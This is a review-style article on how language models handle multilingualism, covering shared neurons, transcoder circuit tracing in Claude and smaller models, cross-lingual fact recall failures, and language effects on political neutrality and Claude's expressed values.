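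The method comes from *How Do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), an earlier study led by Yiran Zhao, who also co-led the paper by Chen and colleagues. They list the 2024 study among those that found models tend to "think in English", but conclude that newer models have moved beyond this.

Neurons related to all six languages count as shared, and a language's remaining neurons count as exclusive. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Switching off either group badly damaged the model, while switching off the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity.

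To compare the groups, Chen and colleagues divided the rise in perplexity by the number of neurons switched off:

importance = (rise per shared neuron) / (rise per exclusive neuron)

In Llama 1 and the Qwen1.5 models, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 models, released later in 2024, losing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than losing the exclusive ones. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons also grew from one generation to the next, and it correlated strongly with scores on multilingual tests (0.92 on average within a series).

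The researchers tried to apply this finding by training only selected neurons on 100,000 documents per language. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the shared neurons already mattered most, training the exclusive neurons raised scores on school maths problems by an average of 4.0 points across five languages, while training random neurons lowered them by 0.6 points. In the less developed Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared neurons raised scores by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones.

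The trend is striking, but it doesn't establish "abstract thought". A neuron that every piece of text needs, perhaps for keeping vectors at the right scale, would count as shared, and removing it would do enormous damage even if it represented no concept. The random control doesn't rule this out, because most random neurons are unimportant. The label "exclusive" is also misleading. A neuron related to five of the six languages isn't shared by all of them, so it counts as exclusive to each of the five.

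### Where the interventions agree and conflict

In the patching, mixing and steering experiments, moving content from one language to another produced sensible output. This would be hard to explain if models processed each language separately. The evidence is strongest for common words, simple facts and basic grammar in languages with plenty of training text. Swahili appears only in the neuron study, which provides the least evidence about concepts.

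Language is also partly separable from content. Dumas and colleagues changed the language of an answer without changing its concept, and Schut and colleagues did much the same with facts. The separation isn't perfect, since topic vectors from different languages have a similarity of about 0.8 rather than being identical.

The studies conflict mainly over English vectors. Schut and colleagues found that these steered best, while Wu and colleagues found them roughly level with native-language ones. They could both be right, because their tests differed. Getting a model to write a particular word is harder than making its text more positive, so a less accurate vector should reduce success more on the word task. Schut and colleagues also used larger models, with at least 27 billion parameters, which may have affected the result.

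This finding could also be compatible with Chen and colleagues' claim that newer models have become language-neutral, although the two seem to conflict, especially since both studies include a version of Llama 3.1. All six languages can share a neuron that still writes a concept in a direction closest to the English word. Neither counting shared neurons nor patching in an average can reveal this bias toward English.

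## What do traced circuits show?

Dumas and colleagues copied the state for "Buch" onto "citron" and got 书, which showed that a concept can cross from one language to another. Their experiment didn't identify the steps the model takes between reading the word and writing the answer. Circuit tracing is an attempt to find those steps by diagramming, for one prompt at a time, which parts of the model influenced which others.

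### From features to a graph

Single neurons are poor units for such a diagram because many respond to several unrelated things. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the neurons with features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally responds to a single recognisable thing.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the equations. Let x_ℓ be the residual-stream vector that the feed-forward part of layer ℓ reads, and y_ℓ the vector that it adds. The transcoder first computes how active each of its features in that layer is:

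a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

Each row of the matrix E_ℓ describes the input that one feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets an activity to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The transcoder then estimates y_ℓ from the active features in this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The matrix Dₖ→ℓ holds what the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. Because a feature can write to every later layer, a single feature can replace a long chain of near-copies, which keeps the diagram smaller. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and y and penalizes having many features active. The sparse autoencoder that Brinkmann and colleagues used reconstructs its input vector. A transcoder instead predicts the feed-forward part's output for that vector, so it can replace that part.

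A transcoder is an imperfect substitute for a model's feed-forward parts. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward parts of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, the result chose the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's estimate is off, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, though the steps that lead to it could still differ from the original's.

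An attribution graph is a map of this repaired model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source and w is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold. In the Dallas example, suppose a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature has activity 3 and a weight of 1, and an error term contributes −0.4. "Say Austin" receives 2 + 3 − 0.4 = 4.6, of which the Texas feature accounts for 2.

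About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes roughly nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in three languages: `The opposite of "small" is "`, `Le contraire de "petit" est "` and `"小"的反义词是"`. The model completed these with "large", "grand" and 大.

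The three graphs are similar. At the word for "small", features that respond to smallness in many languages become active. At the end of the prompt, words such as "contraire" activate multilingual antonym features. The smallness and antonym features together lead to multilingual "say large" features. Other features track the language, mainly from the opening quotation mark and its surroundings, and activate features for saying "large" in that language.

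So the computation has three parts, which the researchers call the operation (antonym), the operand (small) and the language. To test whether the parts are separate, they suppressed the features for one part, switched on features taken from a different prompt, and left the rest alone. A negative strength in this table means that they pushed the original features below zero:

| Part changed | Strength of old and new features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
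|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | −5× and +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | −0.5× and +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | −5× and +6× | 大 | "big" | "grand" |

The synonym features and the "hot" features came from English prompts, yet they produced French answers to the French prompt and Chinese answers to the Chinese one. In the synonym test, the "say large" features became much less active while features earlier in the circuit did not change, as the graph predicts if the antonym features lead to "say large".

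These swaps are better evidence when they work at close to natural strength, where 1× is the activity the new features had on their own prompt. The synonym swap took effect at about 4× in all three languages, and the researchers call the strength they used unnatural. A push that large could exaggerate how much the model normally depends on these features. But the swap may need a large push only because the transcoder captures just part of how the model represents "synonym", so the researchers have to amplify that part to make up for the rest. The operand swap worked at 1.5×, close to natural levels, so I think it is the best evidence of the three.

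The features overlap less across languages than the diagrams suggest. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) mattered enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. Some of the others may have fallen just below the pruning cut-off in one language. The model may also rely on somewhat different features in each language, and grouping them by hand under one label such as "small" may hide this.

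Transcoders also tend to split one idea into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve English prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. If a single English word has no common feature across English prompts, we shouldn't expect perfect overlap between English and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they observe as a lower bound.

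These graphs are hard to reconcile with separate processing (hypothesis 4). They also count against translation into English and back (hypothesis 1), because the simplified French and Chinese graphs contain no group of features specific to English. But a feature that stood for the English word "small" and became active whenever the model read "petit" or 小 would also look multilingual. To distinguish such a feature from a truly multilingual one, we need to know how it connects to the output.

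### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual "say large" features often had a stronger direct effect on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more than English answers did on additional features for saying a word in a particular language.

Suppose the multilingual features add 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand". With nothing else active, the model writes "large". A French quotation mark activates features that add another 4 to "grand", which raises its score to 5, so the model writes "grand" instead. The multilingual features contribute the same scores in both cases, but the model needs additional features to write the French word.

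The real English circuit is slightly less direct than this. Features for an English quotation mark raise the English word mainly by suppressing other features that would have lowered it. One of the suppressed features raises words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers them in other languages, especially English.

This helps explain why the logit lens can show English words on a French prompt. The flower example assumed that a neutral concept matches the English word best, and researchers found something close to that in a working model.

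Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use "genuinely multilingual features" and that English is the default output, which is closest to hypothesis 2. A default output is a narrower finding than a concept that leans towards English, because it concerns how features connect to words rather than what the features respond to. A model's features for largeness could respond equally well to any language and still connect most strongly to English words.

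### How much do translations share?

One antonym can't show how common this arrangement is. For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each version. If F is the set for one version and G the set for another, then

overlap = (features in both F and G) / (features in F or G)

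If each version activates 100 features in some layer and 40 are common to both, together they activate 160 distinct features, and the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Two texts can therefore share many of their features and still get a low score. Some features, such as ones for punctuation, are active in almost any text, so the researchers compared each result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

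Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Anthropic summarises the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as more than twice that in the smaller 18-layer model. The difference between the models was larger for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese than for English and French, which share an alphabet and many words. The higher sharing in Haiku is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that shared neurons matter more in newer models, but this comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size.

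Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap rises with the length of the text. This could be a flaw in the measure, since longer texts might give irrelevant features more chances to become active in both versions. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then the last ones. Sentence length doesn't change much over a paragraph, so irrelevant activity should affect both comparisons about equally.

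The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Both results, which the researchers present as preliminary, fit the idea that the model represents meaning more fully later in a text. They also suggest that short prompts like "the opposite of small" may understate how much a model shares across languages when it has more context.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three more sentences in the same languages, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The key features that were active in every language made up 0.8–2.6% of the nodes, but 10–58% of the paths through the graphs included them. These few shared features carried a disproportionate share of the computation, but even at the highest figure, about two fifths of the paths bypassed them.

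### Models trained with less English, or none

Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Claude on a different mix of languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues instead trained their own models for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (revised February 2026). The four main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters each. They were trained on web text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In the 90% model, each of these four languages makes up 2.5% of the training text, or roughly 89 million tokens.

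A fifth model of the same kind was trained without English, on equal parts of the other four languages. The researchers also trained smaller four-layer models on simple stories, and included Llama-3.2-1B for comparison. They gave their own models a single tokenizer built from equal amounts of all five languages, so that any change in the results would come from the training text rather than from how the tokenizer splits words.

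To measure how multilingual a feature is, they found the 100 passages that activated it most strongly and calculated the share p of these in each language. The score is the entropy of those shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −Σ p log p / log 5

For example:

| Languages of the 100 passages | Score |
|---|---|
| 20 in each of the five languages | 1.00 |
| 40 English, 30 French, 30 German | 0.68 |
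| 50 Arabic, 50 Chinese | 0.43 |
| 100 Arabic | 0.00 |

Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often. In all four mixtures, the average was low in the first layers, rose towards the middle and fell again near the output. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same rise and fall, apart from a jump in its final layer that may come from how its transcoder was trained. In the four-layer models, all layers had similar scores.

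The model without English had the same curve, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. So a model doesn't need English, or any dominant language, to develop features that work across languages. The need to connect each language to English can't be the only reason that languages share features.

The researchers go further and call the shared space a "fundamental architectural property". I don't think they have shown this, because their main experiments varied the data and kept the architecture the same. The pattern did disappear when they used models with only four layers, but those models were also trained on much simpler text. They also call the shared space a "pivot language", which is confusing because in the model trained without English, the space is not any language.

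The entropy score is also flawed, because a feature that responds to commas or digits would score close to 1 without representing any shared meaning. It rises with the number of languages, however similar they are. In the table, a feature for three European languages scores higher than one for Arabic and Chinese, although the second would be much better evidence of a common concept because Arabic and Chinese share neither a script nor much vocabulary. The overlap test on Claude is less prone to these problems, since it compares translations with unrelated text.

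The attribution graphs add some of the missing evidence about meaning. When the models had to continue "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the graphs for all five languages had groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. Prompts about days of the week and opposites gave the same result. Circuits for prepositions and determiners stayed mostly specific to one language, which fits Schut and colleagues' finding that function words rarely pass through English.

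Some graphs from the model trained on 90% English data had no English group in the late layers, so even that model didn't always depend on English. Where the tokenizer kept words whole, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning in different languages.

### How the small models choose a language

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language swap used features from the first few layers. Harrasse and colleagues found similar early features only sometimes, for instance after an opening quotation mark. In their models, the choice of output language depended mainly on a small number of features in the last layers. These features are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language, whereas most transcoder features are inactive on most tokens.

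The researchers could predict how active these late features would be by adding up the effects of early features and input tokens. So information about the language seems to pass through the middle layers alongside the shared concepts, which is consistent with probes being able to recover the language from every layer of Llama.

The researchers then removed the late features for one language and added those for another, setting them to the levels they had when the prompt was translated into that language. Words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible next words. Getting exactly the right word usually required changing more features or trying many intervention strengths. The late features clearly affect the language of the answer, but they don't control it alone.

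Dominant languages had fewer of these always-active features than other languages, in both the trained models and Llama. Harrasse and colleagues see this as a sign that English is the default output and so needs less explicit support. This matches the Claude result, although the methods differed. The Claude study looked at the strength of connections on a single prompt, while Harrasse and colleagues counted features across large amounts of text.

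### Why the small models fail outside English

Even with shared features, the models did better in English than in the other languages. Much of this gap seems to come from how strongly the shared features activate. When Harrasse and colleagues asked the models for the opposite of "men", the graphs for correct answers contained a group of features for men and women. For Arabic, this group was missing in the model trained on 90% English text but appeared in the one trained on 50%.

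The researchers think two circuits compete on this prompt. One leads to "women", while the other copies "men" from the question. When the model answered wrongly, they strengthened the first circuit and weakened the second, and the model then answered correctly. But they searched over strengths from 1 to 30 in each direction. With so many settings to try, a push towards "women" might produce the word whether or not a weak circuit had caused the mistake.

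The second task was to complete lists such as "Football, cycling, baseball are all". The model trained on equal amounts of all five languages failed only in Arabic. Boosting the features for saying "sports" fixed this failure. Those features were most active on the English version, even though English made up no more of the training text than the other languages.

This points to tokenization. Arabic words took 1.97 tokens on average and English words 1.53. The tokens differed more in content than in number. By the researchers' count, 89% of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", while the Arabic for "the radar" becomes pieces like "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first layers, up to about layer 3, then have to put the word back together before later layers can use its meaning. The more fragments a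 word had, the weaker its connection to the features needed for the answer.

The paper describes this in one place as the tokenizer's bias towards English, but its results also show that tokenizers built for each language alone would have needed almost as many tokens (for Arabic, the ratio was 1.06). This suggests that the shared tokenizer gives Arabic a fair share of the vocabulary. The method of building tokens from frequent letter sequences suits English words better than Arabic ones, whose parts are often interleaved. Giving Arabic more training text or more tokens might therefore not close the gap.

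Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Arabic, Chinese or German, then updated the transcoder to match. They reasoned that the features that changed most had been limiting the model's performance. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the altered features raised the probability of words in the target language. The middle layers changed much less, which suggests the shared concepts were already usable.

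Fine-tuning doesn't have to change the layers that cause a problem. Making Arabic words more likely in the last layer is an easy way to predict Arabic text better, even if the real problem is in the first layers. The early layers did change somewhat, though. Fine-tuning improved the assembly of words in Arabic and German but made fragmentation worse in Chinese, for which the researchers have only a tentative explanation. These results all come from models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, and bigger models may have enough capacity to handle fragments without much loss.

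### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs keep attention fixed, so they show what information moved between two positions but not why it moved. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name came up earlier, but not how the model selected it over the other words in the text.

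The trace of the antonym prompt has the same gap at its most important step. In the original graphs, features for "small" lead to features for "large", and the antonym features affect this step by changing where the model attends, an influence the method couldn't trace. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that some attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, turn a meaning into its opposite.

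Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to check. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score, which they split into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + remaining terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activity and direction of a feature at the position that receives the information, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the position that supplies it. W is a matrix belonging to the head, and the remaining terms cover constants and errors. For example, a large contribution from the pair "opposite" and "adjective" would mean that the head attends to adjectives when the text requires an opposite.

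On the French prompt, a limited set of heads performed the step from small to large. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features at the end of the prompt, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict words like "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features at "petit" had a similar but weaker effect. This supports the original guess. The researchers traced only the French version, so we don't know whether the same heads perform this step in English and Chinese.

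Error terms can also hide parts of a circuit. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they couldn't find out why Claude had refused. Text in a language that was rare in the transcoder's training data might cause the same problem. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language because the features would otherwise favour the dominant one.

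Graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where the answer depends on a suppressed feature. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Analyzing each case takes hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The antonym example therefore shows that such a circuit exists, but not how often Claude works this way.

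### Circuits in larger models

Several studies from 2026 look for similar circuits in models with public weights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) comes closest to repeating the Claude experiment. It asks Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words, including "big", "fast" and "hot", in nine languages (54 prompts). The circuits consist of ordinary neurons, without a transcoder, but they still include neurons for the language, such as one in layer 31 for writing Chinese, and neurons for the concept, such as one in layer 16 for "hot" in any language. Llama 3.1 8B is about 45 times the size of the models Harrasse and colleagues trained.

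Transcoders probably don't create the split between concept and language. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions how much transcoders add, arguing that many of their features are essentially single neurons. In one of its examples, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", and the relevant transcoder features in layer 22 all derive from three neurons. Some features combine a few neurons into something more specific than any one of them, so transcoders aren't useless, but the number of features in a graph may overstate how much new structure the graph reveals.

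*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines the same split between language and meaning by studying a failure in which a model switches language mid-answer without being asked. It identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and describes this process as interacting with another that represents meaning. If the two processes are partly separate, the failure makes sense, because language tracking could fail while the representation of meaning stays intact.

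Other studies focus on attention heads, which the first attribution graphs couldn't explain. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) looks for the heads that matter most for translation in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, across all 56 directions between eight languages. Largely the same heads mattered in every direction, as we would expect if the models had no separate circuit for each pair of languages. These heads aren't only for translation, since switching off the ten most helpful ones made both models worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in all eight languages.

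Hebrew and Hindi fitted the common pattern less well. They are less closely related to most European languages in vocabulary or script, but they were also tested on fewer prompt pairs, with 200 for Hebrew and 100 for Hindi against 400 for the others. Smaller samples give noisier rankings, so some of the difference may not be real.

Whether languages share a circuit for grammar depends more on how alike the languages are. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines subject–verb agreement, as in "she writes" and "they write", in 29 languages and five families of models. The attention heads involved were much more alike when both languages change the verb to match its subject than when the comparison included a language that doesn't. *The Same but Different*, an earlier study of English and Chinese, likewise found evidence that models use the same circuit where the two languages use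 the same grammatical process. A model can therefore share a circuit between two languages for one task but not for another.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) studies two-step questions, like the one about Dallas, in two models and five languages. It finds some heads that serve all five languages and others that are specific to one. Switching off the shared heads hurt the models' answers 39 to 89 times as much as switching off random heads. Strengthening the shared heads, with no further training, corrected up to 51.7% of the answers that the models had got wrong in another language.

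This supports part of the diagnosis from the small models, where the needed circuit was often present but too weak. Where the stronger heads corrected a failure, the model must already have had the facts it needed. The remaining failures, close to half even in the best case, could have other causes, such as missing facts. All five languages are well covered in Wikidata, the public database behind the questions, so the study doesn't show whether a stronger circuit would help as much in languages with very little training text.

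## If concepts are shared, why do answers differ between languages?

A model can retrieve the right fact and still give the wrong answer. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). Even with a shared concept of Canada, the model has to connect the Chinese name to that concept, retrieve the right fact and express it in Chinese.

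### How a model recalls a fact

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues studied these steps in three multilingual models, using only facts the models got right. Each fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an answer (Paris). In two of the models, EuroLLM and mT5, the early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's tokens. The relation and the subject then reach the last token of the prompt, where later layers extract the answer.

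To find out when the output language comes in, the researchers copied the state at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. For example, the English prompt might be "France's capital is":

| Prompt that receives the state | Output | What the copied state must contain |
|---|---|---|
| "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (The official language of France is) | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |
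| "La capital de Alemania es" (The capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation reached the last token before information about the language, and the answer came after both. In mT5, which has a different design, the relation and language information arrived at about the same time.

A model's representation of a request for a capital, formed from English text, also works on a country it read about in Spanish. This is good evidence that subjects and relations are largely shared between languages. But when the model retrieves the answer, it looks up something like "the capital of Germany, in Spanish", and this lookup can succeed in one language and fail in another.

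Wang and colleagues describe a different order, in which the model finds the answer in a shared space and then puts it into the output language. The models themselves may differ, since EuroLLM and XGLM were built to be multilingual and Llama 2 was not. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Dumas and colleagues' patching suggests that Llama 2 may already represent Chinese as the output language while the lens still shows "Ottawa".

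### Where recall breaks down

Recall can fail at the first step if the model doesn't recognise the subject. Harrasse and colleagues traced some errors in Arabic to words that the tokenizer had cut into meaningless pieces. Names are especially hard to recognise when the script changes. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) argues that the "language barrier" is often a "script barrier". Unlike Spanish and Japanese, Spanish and Indonesian spell many names alike, so they share tokens that help the model find the fact. The barrier persisted even though the models wrote their reasoning in English.

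In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most errors to the second step, retrieval. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in six languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English answer ever became the top prediction in the middle layers. In the analysis they illustrate with Japanese prompts, the model answered about 21% of questions correctly. For another 17%, the English answer appeared but the model failed to translate it. For the remaining 62%, the right answer never became the top prediction in either language.

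Answers seem to differ partly because the model fails to identify what the question is asking for. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top reading on 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. Lu and colleagues averaged the model's states over prompts that began with five solved examples, then added this average at layer 3 when the model processed prompts without examples. The relation then appeared in the readings more often, and the model gave the right answer more often.

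Their other repair was for the third step, expressing the answer. The model was much better at translating an answer when asked to (56% correct) than at giving it in reply to a factual question (21%). So they took the average difference between its states on the two tasks and added that at layer 21:

Δ = mean h(translation prompts) − mean h(factual questions)

When the English answer was present, the model gave the right final answer 68% of the time, up from 40%. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average.

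Wang and colleagues place the main failure at this third step. Their repair skips the last layers of the model. For each language they fitted a linear map from a late layer n to the final layer N,

f(hₙ) = W·hₙ + b ≈ h_N

using facts that the model already answered correctly. Applied to all the facts, the map did better than the layers it replaced:

| Study | Step repaired | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
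| Wang and colleagues | Expressing the answer | Linear map in place of the last layers | Llama 2: 71.5% to 76.1% correct; BLOOM: 43.2% to 51.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Expressing the answer | Translation vector | English answers converted correctly: 40% to 68% |
| Lu and colleagues | Retrieving the answer | Recall vector, added to the translation vector | Accuracy up 19 points on average with both |

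The two studies attribute errors to different steps largely because they looked at different errors. Wang and colleagues chose facts that the model got right in English and wrong in another language, so it had usually stored the answer in a form it could retrieve. Lu and colleagues counted every error, including those on facts that the model may not have known in any language. Even in Wang and colleagues' study, the linear map removed only about a sixth of Llama 2's errors.

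A model may also give the right answer in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* reports that Qwen-3-32B answered exam questions more accurately when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language (60.5%, up from 51.8%), but the share of its responses in the intended language fell from 45% to 8%. Training only the final layers raised that share above 98% without reducing accuracy. This is further evidence that the last layers control the language of the output separately from its content.

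Lu and colleagues' vectors worked, which suggests that the model often already had the missing facts, because a vector averaged over hundreds of questions can't contain the answer to each one. It could still raise the odds of common answers, such as "Christianity" for a country's religion. Recall also fails within a single language. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly.

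If a model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, using another language may help. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) finds that exploring a question through several languages improved recall in every model tested. Training can help too. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for consistent answers across 12 languages, and their analysis suggests that the models came to rely less on language-specific processing.

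### Do larger models share less?

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, blame inconsistent answers on models that leave the shared space. They gave six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models the same multiple-choice questions in many languages, and measured how often a correct answer in language A was also correct in language B:

transfer(A→B) = (questions right in both A and B) / (questions right in A)

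For Qwen 2.5 3B, transfer averaged 0.60 on a reading test in 122 languages and 0.66 on exam questions in 15. The model's accuracy was 52% on the reading test and 48% on the exam questions, so transfer would average 0.52 and 0.48 even if success in one language were unrelated to success in another. Most of the apparent transfer on the reading test is therefore what we would expect by chance.

Lim and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer choices in the question's language and in English translation. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English versions were more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the versions in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. Models generally answered less accurately and less consistently in languages where they favored English less. This link was weaker in larger models on two of the three benchmarks,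 where the largest models seemed better able to retrieve knowledge within each language.

Tokenization might explain some of the correlation. The researchers averaged probability over the tokens of each answer. When a tokenizer cuts a word into many pieces, the later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones. This could raise the average and make the model seem to favour the languages whose words the tokenizer splits most.

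Their steering experiment is better evidence. They shifted a model's states toward English by adding the average difference between its states on English questions and on the same questions in another language. This made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, and shifting the states the opposite way made it worse. The method did little for larger models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it sometimes appeared to make answers more consistent but less accurate, which can happen when a model repeats mistakes from its English answers.

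This could be consistent with the earlier evidence, from the neurons Chen and colleagues studied and from Claude's features, that newer or larger models share more across languages. A larger model has room for both more shared features and more separate routes to facts it learned in a particular language.

Those separate routes can be useful. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and compared each with an English translation. Some have the same answer everywhere, such as questions in maths or physics. Others depend on local knowledge that is rarely written down in English, for example about traditional instruments or folk practices. These are the percentages of correct answers:

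| Model | Same answer everywhere: original / English | Local knowledge: original / English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 / 53.8 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

English helps the small Llama model, but the frontier models do better in the original language, especially on local knowledge. Some of this gap is probably due to the translations, which GPT-5.5 produced. Gemini loses almost six points in English even on questions where local knowledge shouldn't matter, and the name of a folk instrument is harder to translate than a physics problem. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that these models always work best through English.

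### Political neutrality in 16 languages

Opinions are harder to study than facts because there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each model with itself. They had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and renewable energy, in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. A probe trained on the first two sets placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). Their average score is the model's "neutral point" for that topic in that language.

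Of the systematic variation in these neutral points, 62% was related to language, 26% to topic and 12% to the choice of model, which is where the finding that language matters about five times as much as the model comes from. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages on the same topic, in the same language and by the same model, mostly because the ten prompts were worded differently. Language therefore accounts for about 7% of all the variation, and the model for 1% to 2%.

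Hardly any of the language effect was a general lean towards "in favour" or "against". Answers in one language could be more favourable than those in another on democracy but less favourable on a different topic, so adding a constant can't correct for the effect. The pattern was similar across models, with the average of ten predicting the eleventh fairly well (a mean correlation of 0.61), although the models came from nine developers in five countries.

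All the models received the same translated prompts, so an awkward translation could have shifted them all together. To gauge this, the researchers swapped near-synonyms within one language, such as "about" and "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Wording could thus explain a good part of the language effect, but probably not all of it. The passages that define the scale can also shift the neutral point. If a model's arguments against immigration are milder in Thai, its neutral point in Thai will move even if its neutral passages are the same.

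### Claude's manner in 20 languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported differences between languages in real conversations. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each response with the values it expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy, from a list of 339. The researchers reduced these labels to four scales, which together capture 15% of the variation.

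Claude's answers differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

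The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but people who write in Arabic may still differ from those who write in English in ways that these controls miss. Claude also did the labelling, and it may count a conventional courtesy in Arabic as warmth. Amayuelas and colleagues used prompts that were more closely matched, but few real users would write them.

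### Three explanations

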